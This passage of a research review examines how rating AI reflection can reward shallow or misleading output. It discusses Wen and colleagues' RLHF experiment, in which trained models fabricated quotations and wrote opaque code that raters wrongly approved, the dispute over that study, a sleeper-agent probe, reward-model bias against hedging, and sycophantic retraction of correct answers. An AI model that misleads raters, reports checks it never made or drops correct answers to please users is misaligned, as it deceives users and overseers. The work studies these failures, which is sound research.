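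Scoring reflections against a fixed list of criteria would not remove the difficulty. Leong considers a similar approach, training a model on explicit principles of wisdom, and thinks it safer than rating wisdom directly. But unless developers can instil the principles another way, people still have to rate how well the model follows them, and he fears that this leaves the model too much room to optimise against the raters.

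Leong prefers imitation. Developers would train a separate model on the writing and conversation of each person they consider wise, if possible without reinforcement learning. Each model would predict what its person would say, and that person can often check the prediction. For someone who has died, developers can withhold part of their writing and test the model on it. Leong also thinks a model does less harm if it fools people about what a philosopher would say than if it fools them about what is true. Users may also be more cautious about advice from several imitated people, because those people visibly disagree. He calls his assessments "hot-takes" and points out that good data may be hard to get and that a model might still learn goals its developers did not intend.

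Imitation removes the reward for impressing a rater, but it can still produce shallow reflection. When a good doctor writes "I would want to look that up", she has noticed a gap in her own knowledge. A model that copies the sentence learns where her gaps are, but its own gaps are elsewhere. In *First Try Matters*, more examples of error-fixing reflection did not make models better at fixing wrong answers. That result fits this concern, though the examples came from mathematics and not from wise advisers. Johnson and colleagues' standard of what a wise person would do has the same problem.

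### Would better metacognition reduce the urge to please?

A more hopeful argument treats metacognition as a remedy for bad ratings. People make many mistakes on a first attempt, but they have learned to stop and check, and language models seem to have fewer such habits. A model that acquired them would produce fewer plausible but wrong answers. It might also notice when it was agreeing with a user for no good reason, which would reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Cao and colleagues' results support part of this argument, because their models had usable estimates of their own errors but did not act on them.

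But noticing mistakes isn't enough to prevent sycophancy, because if users reward agreement, a model gains by agreeing even when it can tell that they are wrong. Better metacognition might then improve code, where tests expose wrong answers, much more than conversation. Developers who sell systems for unsupervised work have good reason to reward correct results. However, the same systems will probably also talk to people, and training for both would keep some of the incentive to please them.

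In the worked model, better metacognition helps policy R, but not enough to beat the display policy when raters catch only one error in ten. If it raises the share of errors that R corrects from 60 to 90 percent, R overtakes the display policy once raters catch about 19 percent of the remaining errors, down from 28 percent. With raters who catch only 10 percent, R's advantage from checking rises from 0.018 to 0.027 points, which is still less than the 0.05-point bonus for display. Even if R corrected every error, that advantage would be only 0.03 points.

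### Students who write reflections for a grade

Medical schools have had people score reflection for years. Students write essays about their encounters with patients, and teachers assess how well they reflect.

*Learning to care* describes a palliative care course in which students' essays fell into four levels. The lowest was an unfocused description of the meeting. The second was a factual account with no sign of how the experience had affected the student, and the third explored emotions and values. The highest was "committed reflection", in which students discussed what they had learned and how they felt they had changed. A student who knows this scale knows what a top essay should contain, and can write about having changed even if they haven't.

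Most scoring guides for reflective essays assess the process of reflection and not how the student handled the situation, according to *MaReS (Magdeburg Reflective Writing Scoring Rubric for Feedback)*, a pilot study in veterinary medicine. This is reasonable because the essays can be very personal and teachers do not want to judge a student's experience. Johnson and colleagues, however, want evaluators to consider both the process and the outcome. One student in the veterinary study said the feedback had no impact because it dealt with the structure of the text and ignored the situation. Only eight students filled in that evaluation, so it does not show how common this problem is.

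de la Croix and Veen (2018), in *The reflective zombie*, take the problem to its limit in a thought experiment. Their zombies are students whose training has conditioned them to follow prescribed steps of thought in place of real reflection. Tools for measuring reflection might be unable to tell them from students who do reflect. A thought experiment cannot show how many such students exist. It does show that a high score would not rule them out, which is also the difficulty with the two replies about 17 times 24.

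In *To be or not to be a facilitator of reflective learning*, a study of medical teachers in Thailand, a few teachers found it hard to deal with stories that students might have invented. One thought that students "just tried to make up a nice story" and did not want to show anything negative. Other teachers said essays were weak because many Thai students have no practice in expressing their feelings freely. *Learning to care* also mentions the concern that students write what assessors expect.

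Removing the grade may not be enough to make students write truthfully. *The patient as teacher* reports a palliative care project in which taking part was voluntary and the essays received no formal mark. The study still could not establish how truthful the students had been, since they might have wanted to meet expectations anyway. Nearly a third of those who took the course handed in no essay, so the essays came from a partly self-selected group. None of this shows how often students invent stories. A student who did invent one could still have reflected, by thinking hard about a case that never happened.

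The developers of REFLECT, a widely discussed scoring guide, defend the practice, saying it supports formative assessment, in which feedback is meant to help the student improve. *The reliability characteristics of the REFLECT rubric for assessing reflective capacity*, a replication study, accepts that scoring gives teachers a way to assess an important skill, but warns against treating the essay as a final report of the student's reflection. Writing the essay may prompt some reflection, which the score may miss. This is a stronger argument for asking students to write than for ranking them by the result.

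Schaepkens, Veen and de la Croix (2021), in *Is reflection like soap?*, examined 47 reviews of research on reflection in medical education. They report no consensus on what reflection is and no definite evidence on how to foster it. Developers who borrow a scoring guide from this field for language models would inherit the disagreement about what is being scored.

The comparison between students and models is limited, because a student writes a handful of essays and has other reasons to become a good doctor, while reinforcement learning can adjust a model over many thousands of scored replies. But the defence that writing can itself cause reflection may also apply to models. Each word a language model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so a phrase that looks like padding could change what follows.

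### What readers can see in a reasoning text

A rater who wants to reward working reflection has to judge which parts of a text made a difference. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can do this. They used reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 wrote for 15 simple arithmetic problems. To find out which sentences mattered, they removed one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the new version differed in meaning, they counted the removed sentence as influencing the later one.

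Levy and colleagues then gave 50 questions to 80 English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree. Each question marked a target sentence and four earlier sentences. Participants had to identify the only one of the four that had influenced the target. As a hint, they could see how the target would begin without the influential sentence. The researchers did not choose the wrong options to mislead participants, and they paid the better performers a bonus.

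One problem concerned James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target was "Each sprint is 60 meters". The candidates were these:

- A. "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?"
- B. A sentence that restates the problem, including the 60-metre length of each sprint
- C. "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D. "First, let's understand the components here."

The right answer was C, although B seems the obvious choice because it contains the fact that the target repeats. Without the remark about breaking the problem down, the model would have begun "So first, maybe I should find" and taken a different approach.

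On average, participants chose correctly 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The best participant got 48 percent. A background in science or technology, frequent use of AI, and familiarity with reasoning texts each made no significant difference. Participants spent about 52 seconds on each question on average, but those who took longer did no better.

Asking more people helped only partly. For half of the questions, at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, and that answer was right about 40 percent of the time. More raters per reply would reduce the noise in a score, as with regressional Goodhart, but not the errors that raters share. Participants seem to have shared a wrong idea of which sentences mattered in Qwen-3's texts, because they got only 20.9 percent right on them, which is worse than guessing, compared with 37.8 percent on DeepSeek-R1's.

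The test may understate how well people do. When a fact appears twice in a text, removing one copy may change nothing, even if the model uses the fact. In the sprint problem, the 60 metres also appear in the question, so the model could do without B. A participant who chose B may have correctly seen where the target's content came from and still lost the point. The test also measures effects on a later sentence, not on the final answer. Both models solved all 15 problems, and removing "let me break this down" might have led to the same total by a different path.

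This result means that people rating reflection cannot assume that "let me double-check" led to any checking. They would also be wrong to mark down every stock phrase as padding, since some of these phrases affect what follows, though the effect could be to make the next step worse. Levy and colleagues did not ask participants how good the reflection looked, nor did they train a model on the answers. They tested an ability that raters would need in order to reward working reflection for the right reasons. They did not test how well raters would do on texts that contain real errors, where raters could at least redo the arithmetic.

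Another study asked people to rate reasoning texts directly. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared four kinds of text that explain answers to questions about which events overlapped in time:

- reasoning texts by DeepSeek-R1
- summaries of these texts by another model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini
- explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote after the fact
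- correct derivations that a program built from the facts in the passage

They fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on each kind of text in turn and measured how many test questions the models then answered correctly. Separately, they recruited 25 people for each kind. Each person read five examples and rated them from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including whether the person could follow each step.

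Training on R1's reasoning texts led to the highest accuracy in three of the four models, but people rated these texts lowest. Readers gave R1's texts 3.46 for being able to follow each step without confusion, compared with 4.84 for the program's derivations. They also rated R1's texts as more mentally demanding, at 4.65 against 2.31. Readers rated the derivations highest, but these were among the worst training material, so relying on the ratings would have led a developer to choose poor training texts.

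Readers also credited the texts with insight into the model's reasoning that they could not contain. They gave the program's derivations 4.86 for helping people understand why the model reached its conclusion, although no model had produced them. They gave the explanations that GPT-4o-mini added afterwards 4.29. These ratings measure how well a text makes sense of an answer, which it can do even if it played no part in producing that answer. If raters judged the acceptability of a model's explanations, as Johnson and colleagues suggest, they could easily make the same mistake.

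These results do not show that readable reasoning harms a model, because R1's texts also differ from the others in length and detail, and their extra detail may explain why models learned more from them. The study also used a single benchmark and models of at most eight billion parameters. Most importantly, Bhambri and colleagues fine-tuned the models to imitate the texts and did not use the ratings in training. Like Levy and colleagues, they therefore did not test what a model learns when people's ratings are the reward.

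They recommend using reasoning texts only to improve the model's answers and writing separate explanations for users. The reasoning text would then not have to please anyone. But if developers trained the explanations on users' ratings, they would be optimising a text that need not reflect how the model reached its answer. Readers of a humble, well-organised explanation would have even less evidence to judge by than the participants who chose between the four sentences about James.

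## Arguments trained to win approval: a 2024 experiment and the dispute over it

Unlike Levy's and Bhambri's teams, who tested readers without training a model to please them, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on stand-ins for human approval and then asked people whether the models' answers were right (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*). People approved more of the models' answers after the training than before, although the answers were hardly more accurate. A second group later re-ran part of the experiment and blamed much of the effect on faults in the set-up.

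Wen and colleagues call the behaviour "U-sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended". Earlier experiments had mostly produced misleading models on purpose, by prompting them to deceive, fine-tuning them on bad behaviour, or using rewards that encouraged cheating. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary RLHF would also produce misleading models, and the dispute is largely about whether their training was ordinary.

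### The tasks, the rewards and the raters

One task was reading comprehension, using QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. Each question came with two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model chose one and wrote an argument for it. The other task was writing Python programs to solve problems from a set called APPS. A program counted as right only if it passed all the problem's unit tests, an average of 34, which compare its results on set inputs with the expected ones.

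For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was specific to the task and learned from people's judgements of answers and arguments about reading passages. The other was general and learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two models and pick the better reply.

The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so they watched how people check code. In a pilot, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The training therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This rule correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as two raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). The full set of tests, which better measured whether a program was correct, correlated with raters' verdicts at only 0.49.

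The models were small, at 7 billion parameters. Each first learned to imitate good answers or programs, then was trained with reinforcement learning on one of these rewards.

To measure the effect, Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers for the first task and 10 students who knew Python for the second. Readers could see the passage and had three minutes per question, while programmers had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. For each task, the raters judged answers to 250 questions from the models before and after reinforcement learning. They did not know which model had written each answer, and no rater saw the same question twice. They stated how confident they were that an output was right, and anything above 50 percent counted as approval. Raters earned more for correct verdicts, an incentive for accuracy that most people who rate chatbots do not have.

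### Where the extra approval went

| Training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

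The last column shows the false positive rate, which Wen and colleagues calculated only on questions that the models got wrong both before and after training. This rate rose by 24.1 points in reading and 18.3 in programming, which are the paper's best-known figures. With the task-specific reward model, raters ended up being wrong on these questions more than half the time.

Accuracy barely changed, and treating it as constant lets us estimate how many of the extra approvals went to wrong outputs. In programming, approval rose by 14.3 points and the raters' error rate by 14.4, so practically all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. In reading with the task-specific reward model, the raters' error rate rose by 15.6 points and approval by only 6.0. For every 100 answers, raters must have approved about 11 more wrong ones and about 5 fewer right ones, so training on this task did not just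 make all answers more convincing.

Error rates rose for 71 percent of the raters with the task-specific reward model, 76 percent with the general one and 90 percent in programming, so a few gullible raters could not have produced the overall increase alone. The evidence is weakest in programming, where the 90 percent was nine people and the p-value was 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The raters did not put in less effort, either. Readers used their full three minutes for both models, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

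Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards only for correct answers or programs that passed every test, and had people judge 160 of the questions again. Accuracy rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate grew much less than under the imperfect rewards. In the reading task, these models' arguments were generally unconvincing, and raters often chose "unsure", because the reward did nothing to improve the explanations. So the misleading outputs came from a reward that a wrong but persuasive output could earn, not from reinforcement learning itself.

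### How the trained models persuaded people

Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often had noticeable flaws. It might start by defending option A and finish by defending B, or invent evidence that was irrelevant or made no sense. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. On a question about redirecting funds to open-access journals, both versions of the model chose the wrong answer, that publishers would gain funds. The untrained version gave a loose argument about costs and submissions, while the trained version produced what looked like quotations from the article, with named researchers and sums in billions of dollars. The rater approved the trained version's answer, writing that the statistics in the article supported it.

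The trained model also picked real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, and its faulty causal reasoning became harder to spot. These errors are difficult to catch in three minutes, even with the text open, because a rater who finds a quoted sentence still has to work out whether it supports the conclusion.

In the programming task, wrong programs from the trained model could pass all of the three to five tests that a rater wrote, though the model had never seen those tests. Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first one. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8 percent of the full test set and the untrained model's passed 58.3 percent, but the rater accepted only the trained model's program. The untrained model had put its main check in a separate, clearly named function, where the rater could see the mistake. The trained model had written nested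 loops that were hard to follow, so the rater relied on tests, which the program passed.

The trained model's wrong programs generally had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. They also had fewer of the lines that raters check first, such as ones that might read past the end of a list. The raters' shortcuts had worked because obvious slips and deeper errors used to occur together. Training removed the obvious slips but not the deeper errors, an example of causal Goodhart.

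The change in the reading arguments matters most for reflection. In the worked model, the display policy gets a bonus for text that never stops to admit a mistake. An argument that begins with A and ends with B is poor, but the inconsistency shows readers that the model had no firm grounds for its choice, and training on approval removed that warning.

### Why probes missed it

A model's activations might reveal that its text is misleading. An earlier team had built a probe, a simple detector that reads activations, for a "sleeper agent". Researchers had trained this model to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. The probe used the difference in activations between answering "yes" and "no" to the question of whether the model is a helpful AI. It then measured how far the activations on a new piece of code leaned toward either answer. Given one flawed and one sound program,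 it would rank them correctly 99.3 percent of the time.

Wen and colleagues tried to improve on this method. They trained a small neural network on the activations, searched over layers and settings, and reported the best result they found. The network still detected the sleeper agent well but did little better than guessing on their own model.

A sleeper agent switches between two kinds of behaviour, and the switch probably leaves a clear trace. A model that has only learned which programs earn rewards may not represent anywhere that a particular program is wrong. The probe's failure doesn't prove there was nothing to find, since a probe built around a different question might have done better. But success at catching planted deception is weak evidence that a probe would catch habits, such as shallow reflection, that a model picked up because raters liked them.

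### The re-examination

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs may largely explain the original paper's findings. They had set out to extend the work and began by reproducing it. When they ran the original code, the reward rose during training while accuracy slipped, as in the original paper. But each trained model gave the same letter about 98 percent of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The published starting model already answered B in 88.5 percent of cases.

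A model can answer B every time without using the story, so Chandna and colleagues checked how much of each story the model had received. The code cut each story to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. They gave GPT-4o both versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to answer the question. In about 86 to 88 percent of cases, it did not. This estimate relies on GPT-4o's judgment, but GPT-4o answered more than 90 percent of the questions correctly from the full text.

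The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the story. Without the story, a reward model cannot tell a real quotation from an invented one, so it can only score how plausible the argument sounds. Wen's team took the idea of withholding the full story from research on debate, but the judges in that research had other help, such as an opposing debater or a tool that marked which quotations were genuine.

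Chandna and colleagues say the paper never mentioned these choices. An appendix table does omit the story from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits the story from the language model's inputs, even though that model received part of it. Readers therefore could not have learned from the table what the reward model saw.

They then repaired the set-up for the general reward model by giving both models the whole story. This required replacing Llama 2 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which accepts longer inputs. They also had the model reason before answering instead of afterwards, and rewrote the prompts to describe a checker that flags quotations not found in the story. Accuracy rose from 49 percent before reinforcement learning to 72 percent after it, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52 to about 50.

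With so many changes at once, it was unclear which ones mattered, so Chandna and colleagues ran another test. They kept the new model and prompts but shortened the stories again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that access to the story accounted for most of the improvement. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return.

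That second result weakens Chandna and colleagues' claim that the reward hacking in the original was entirely due to the missing information. When they removed the information again, the hacking did not return, so Llama 2 or the old prompts must have contributed. They did not test these two separately, but argue that either explanation would make the original finding fragile, because it would depend on one old model or on details of the prompt.

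Their definition of reward hacking is also narrower than the original claim, because it excludes runs in which reward rises while accuracy stays flat. But Wen and colleagues reported that human raters' approval rose while accuracy stayed flat, which would be enough to mislead users.

### What the re-examination left untested

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They reason that a model has to exploit the reward model before it can exploit people, as Wen and colleagues also describe. Their reasoning is plausible, but it does not settle whether people would catch the repaired model's remaining errors. A model that is right 72 percent of the time still gives wrong answers, and training might have made those more convincing. The false positive rate is measured only on wrong answers, so it could rise even as accuracy improves.

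They also did not retrain with the task-specific reward model. They expect the same problems there, because that model was also trained without the story. Each of their runs took eight high-end graphics processors about three days, and their academic budget could not cover more runs.

For programming, they inspected the code and measured the starting model's accuracy, but did not repeat the reinforcement learning. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The limit may have encouraged dense programs that are harder for people to read, and a model given an incomplete problem may add complicated code to cover cases that the description leaves out. Still, they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

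The programming result is therefore better supported than the reading results. Its reward was deliberately crude, based on how raters behaved. A busy rater would approve the kind of program that passes two easy tests and fails the other 32. The result's weaknesses are that it relies on only ten raters and has not been replicated.

### The reply

Wen's team replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They withheld the article from the reward model to imitate real raters, who have too little time to check a long article for every answer. They had not prompted or fine-tuned the models to deceive, and no reward function directly rewarded deception. They argued that using a reward a model can exploit is not the same as causing the bad behaviour on purpose, since most rewards in practical use can be exploited. They regard intention as a matter of degree and stand by the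 word "unintended". On the shortened stories, they said that common training software also truncates inputs, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts even if the largest laboratories can.

The argument about hurried raters has some merit. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read 3,700 words, so a rater with three minutes has not read the passage, even if it is on the screen. But that rater can still search the passage for a quoted sentence and find that it isn't there. A reward model that isn't given the story cannot do this. It is equivalent to a rater who checks nothing, but the raters in the study checked something, because they were right more often than not before the training.

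The argument about raters' limited time does not justify leaving the story out of the language model's input. For that choice, Wen's team cited the cost of long inputs. Cost may explain it, but a developer who noticed that a model could not see the answers to most of its training questions would treat this as a fault and fix it.

The control run counts slightly in the original authors' favour. When the model was rewarded for correct answers, its accuracy in the reading task improved. If that run used the same shortened stories, which seems likely, the model could still learn something about answering correctly from the text it saw, perhaps from the minority of questions that the opening of the story settles. The persuasion reward did not encourage that learning.

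### What happens when someone lacks the facts

Both sides accept that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading people. Chandna and colleagues say so explicitly and point to models trained on the reactions of users rather than paid raters. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024) described further training a safety-trained model to earn users' thumbs-up. The reward went up, but in rare cases the model behaved harmfully, for example with a user whose stored profile mentioned a methamphetamine addiction. The two groups disagree about how closely the 2024 experiment resembles normal training, and therefore about how large the effect would be elsewhere.

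The re-examination is persuasive on that question for the reading task. The 24.1- and 23.5-point rises in false positives should not serve as estimates of RLHF's effect when the model and its grader both have the relevant documents. In the one case tested, a model with the documents learned to answer better.

But people will want to train models on questions where no such documents exist. For example, someone rating advice about lending money to a brother cannot look up whether he will repay it. The worked model gives a reason to expect trouble on such questions. Without the story, a reward model catches almost no errors and a language model can correct almost none, and either gap is enough to leave real checking with no advantage over persuasive writing. The repaired set-up closed both gaps, and accuracy rose. The further test by Chandna and colleagues is a reason for caution, because a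 model that cannot learn to be right will not always drift towards worse answers, and its behaviour depends on where it starts.

Nobody has yet run the most informative version of the experiment, which would give the language model the full story, withhold it from the reward model, and have people judge the wrong answers before and after training. Chandna and colleagues gave both models either the full story or only its first few hundred words. Realistically, a capable model will have read everything while the rater has not, a situation that Lang and colleagues analyse mathematically. If the false positive rate rose under these conditions, the rise could not be explained by the language model having to guess.

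### Arguments are not reflection

People in this experiment rated programs and arguments for an answer. They did not rate reflection itself, and training did not specifically reward the models for doubting themselves, checking their work or stating their limits. The training signals came from reward models or two automatic tests, and people's verdicts were used only to measure the outcome. The experiment is still closer to the question of shallow reflection than the studies of readers are, because the models were trained on a stand-in for approval and the results misled some people.

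A reflective model could earn approval the same way the reading model did. When it writes "I went back to the passage, and the third paragraph confirms B", it is both reporting a check and arguing for B. A grader without the passage would have to take the report on trust, just as the reward models accepted invented quotations. A model trained on that grader's scores could learn to report checks it never made.

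Training for approval made arguments more consistent and authoritative, but it might have the opposite effect on reflection. Raters might reward visible hesitation, and a model could learn to fake the kind of change of mind that Wen's models learned to hide. Excessive confidence would then be the wrong sign to look for when trying to detect shallow reflection.

The raters' task also differed from rating reflection. Wen and colleagues asked them whether an answer was correct, could compare every judgment with a known answer, and paid them more for judging correctly. When people rate how humble or careful a reflection seems, there is usually no known answer to compare their ratings with and no bonus for accuracy.

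## Confidence, doubt and changes of mind

"I'm sure" and "I may be wrong" are the shortest reflective statements a model can make. They are also the easiest to test, because researchers can ask questions with known answers and check whether the model expressed doubt about the ones it got wrong. Researchers have measured how people and models trained as graders score such statements, and some have used the scores to train models.

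### How hedged answers score

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) sorted expressions of confidence into strengtheners, such as "I'm 100% certain", and weakeners, such as "I'm not sure, maybe". An answer with neither is a plain statement. They used an open-source reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score questions of the form "What is the capital of X?", each paired with a phrase such as "I think it's". Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners −1.86.

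Under the Bradley–Terry formula, those scores would mean that raters pick the plain version over the hedged one more than 99 times in 100. The preference data behind the reward model shows a much milder dislike of hedging. Zhou and colleagues examined four datasets and found weakeners in 5.02 percent of rejected texts and 4.47 percent of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, texts with weakeners won 9 percent less often than plain texts. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so raters didn't favor emphasis either. The reward model seems to have turned a small human bias into a heavy penalty. This comparison is rough because the texts that people judged differed in many ways besides their hedges.

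The behaviour of trained models fits this account. Base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families used more expressions of uncertainty than of certainty, while RLHF-trained models from the same families used more expressions of certainty. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine chat models from 2023 to express their certainty or explain their reasoning, 47 percent of the answers that included expressions of certainty were wrong.

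They also ran a game that shows how the hedges raters mark down can help people decide when to rely on an answer. Participants saw a trivia question about an obscure capital and an AI agent's reply, then chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up. They relied on plain statements nearly 90 percent of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, so readers treat an answer without a hedge as certain. In one version, the agent hedged on exactly the answers it got wrong, and 97 percent of participants' decisions were correct. In another, the agent confidently gave five wrong answers early on. Participants then averaged 86 percent correct in the later rounds, even though the hedges were reliable again. A group whose agent had instead hedged needlessly on five right answers averaged 98 percent.

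Stating high confidence as a number can also raise a reply's score. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached confidence scores from 0 to 10 to replies in a standard test set for reward models. Given two copies of the same reply, the reward models favoured the one with the higher confidence score, whether the reply was good or bad.

They tried two corrections. One retrains the reward model so that a chosen reply scores higher with high confidence and a rejected reply scores higher with low confidence. The other keeps the reward model and changes how training uses its score:

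reward = r + 2 × (r − running average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Here r is the reply's score with the confidence statement removed, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the running average is 1.0. A weak reply with r = 0.4 gets a reward of −0.08 if it states a confidence of 0.9, and 0.76 if it states 0.2. A strong reply with r = 1.6 gets 2.08 at a confidence of 0.9 and 1.24 at 0.2. High confidence therefore raises the reward only when the reply scores above average.

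Both corrections improved calibration over ordinary RLHF in Llama 3 and Mistral models, with similar or better accuracy. On a set of school mathematics problems, the first correction reduced the Llama model's calibration error by 6.44 points. But neither correction uses an answer key, so a reply counts as good if raters like it or the reward model scores it highly. If persuasive wrong answers get high ratings, as they often did from the raters in Wen's experiment, both methods would reward a model for stating high confidence in those answers.

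### Whether the bias persists

Recent reward models still have the bias against hedging. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the one that Zhou's team had probed and the top model in a public ranking. The researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers to questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. Adding this hedge to the right answer reduced the reward models' accuracy at scoring it above a wrong one by an average of 22.6 percent. All five also tended to score a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it.

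Fein and colleagues removed much of this bias by finding a direction in each reward model's activations that separated hedged answers from direct ones, and subtracting it. The reward models then tended to favour hedged answers on questions they would otherwise have judged wrongly, and direct answers on the rest. Their average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1 percent. This suggests that the reward models already had some information about which questions warranted doubt, but the bias had hidden it.

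Training against a biased reward model does not always make a model overconfident. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against one of those five reward models. Training alone did not change the model's stated confidence or its accuracy. When the researchers added a penalty for long replies, replies became shorter, but stated confidence rose and accuracy on open trivia questions fell. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

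They argue that the penalty shifted optimisation from length to another feature that the reward model scored highly. Their reward model was also the one whose preferred confidence labels best matched correctness in Fein and colleagues' tests, which may be why it did no damage by itself. The experiment covered only one small model and one reward model. Even so, a developer who penalises long, empty double-checks should also measure confidence and accuracy, because shorter reflection could be more confident and less accurate.

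### Answers dropped under challenge

When a user asks "Are you sure?", the question invites the model to reflect, and models often apologise and drop a correct answer. Research on this behaviour draws heavily on work by Sharma and colleagues from 2023. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) summarises that work as arguing that human preference data can reward a model for being agreeable.

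Changing an answer is the right response when the answer is wrong, so a study has to count corrections as well as new errors. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports both for one Qwen and one Llama model. The challenges to their answers included a bare "Are you sure?", appeals to authority and emotional appeals. The models switched to a wrong answer 41.8 and 43.1 percent of the time when they had been right, but to the right answer only 12.5 and 14.0 percent of the time when they had been wrong.

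Suppose the Qwen model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and a user challenges every answer. At those rates it loses about 29 right answers and gains about 4, ending with 45. Challenges would lower either model's accuracy unless its initial accuracy was below about 25%.

Larger models have a better balance of losses and repairs. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested eight models from two families and found that the two rates become roughly equal at 7 to 8 billion parameters, contrary to its prediction that losses would dominate at every size. Equal rates still lower accuracy if a model is right more than half the time, because it has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to repair. The study also distinguishes switching to a wrong answer from dropping an answer without committing to another. For one small Qwen model, counting the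 two together reversed the comparison between emotional challenges and simple ones.

A challenge can combine social pressure with evidence. Nikeghbal and colleagues tested evidence alone. They had models write arguments for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, then showed these arguments to models that had answered correctly, with no user expressing disagreement. The seven models gave up between 17.5 and 97.3 percent of their right answers, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave up 23.4 percent. When the argument was also presented as the model's own, written in an earlier session, the rate rose by an average of 7.1 percentage points and by as much as 18.7.

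The most detailed recent measurements are in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, by Huang and Zhang (2026). They replayed conversations with eleven frontier models, comparing versions that included a user's challenge with otherwise identical versions that left it out. The comparison matters because a model asked the same question twice sometimes changes its answer without any pressure. Most of the questions were moral vignettes, for which the researchers did not treat any answer as correct.

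Models that yielded to one kind of pressure did not reliably yield to another. When a user stated a fairly confident opposing opinion, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 points more often than in the control, but a mild challenge that asserted no opinion added only 4.7 points. For Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, the opposing opinion added 13.1 points and the mild challenge added 21.7. Across the models, the rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated, so a single "sycophancy" score would not show which kind a model handles badly.

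Huang and Zhang also replaced the model's first answer with text they chose. With a full rationale in its own words, the model resisted the opposing opinion slightly better than with a bare verdict, by 3.1 points on average. Filler of the same length, which claimed careful deliberation but contained no argument, had much of the same effect. Shallow reflection can thus affect the model as well as the user. A model that reads it back may become less likely to change its answer, even though the text gives no reason to keep it.

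On arithmetic questions, one model reworked the problem under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without showing any work. Inserting a derivation could make a model keep its answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. A model that never changes its answer may therefore be as unreflective as one that always does.

A change of mind would at least be informative if models gave up mainly the answers they were unsure of. Huang and Zhang found some evidence that they do. The effects of pressure were about 40 points larger on vignettes where a model's own repeated answers were divided. But *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), a study of peer pressure, found that initial confidence barely predicted which answers would change, scoring 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Inserted answers with no named speaker overturned 52 to 70 percent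 of the initial answers that models had been more than 99 percent confident in. The models then typically gave the new, wrong answer a probability of about 0.92. The two studies used different questions and forms of pressure, which may explain the disagreement. In the second study, the model's confidence would not have warned a user either before or after the change.

### Why asking for more doubt would not fix both habits

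A grader who marks down hedges and rewards agreement pushes a model to express less doubt and to give way when challenged. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. The grader scores "Canberra" above "I'm not sure, but I think it's Canberra". If the user then says it must be Sydney, the grader may score "You're right, I apologise" above a polite defence of Canberra. Training on these scores would teach the model to drop the hedge from its first reply and retract a correct answer in its second.

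Fein and colleagues found both biases in the same five reward models. To test for a bias towards agreement, they took questions on which a reward model could identify the right answer unaided and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models favoured the user's wrong answer in 24 to 63 percent of cases. The user made the suggestion before any reply, so the test shows a reward for agreement but does not directly measure retractions.

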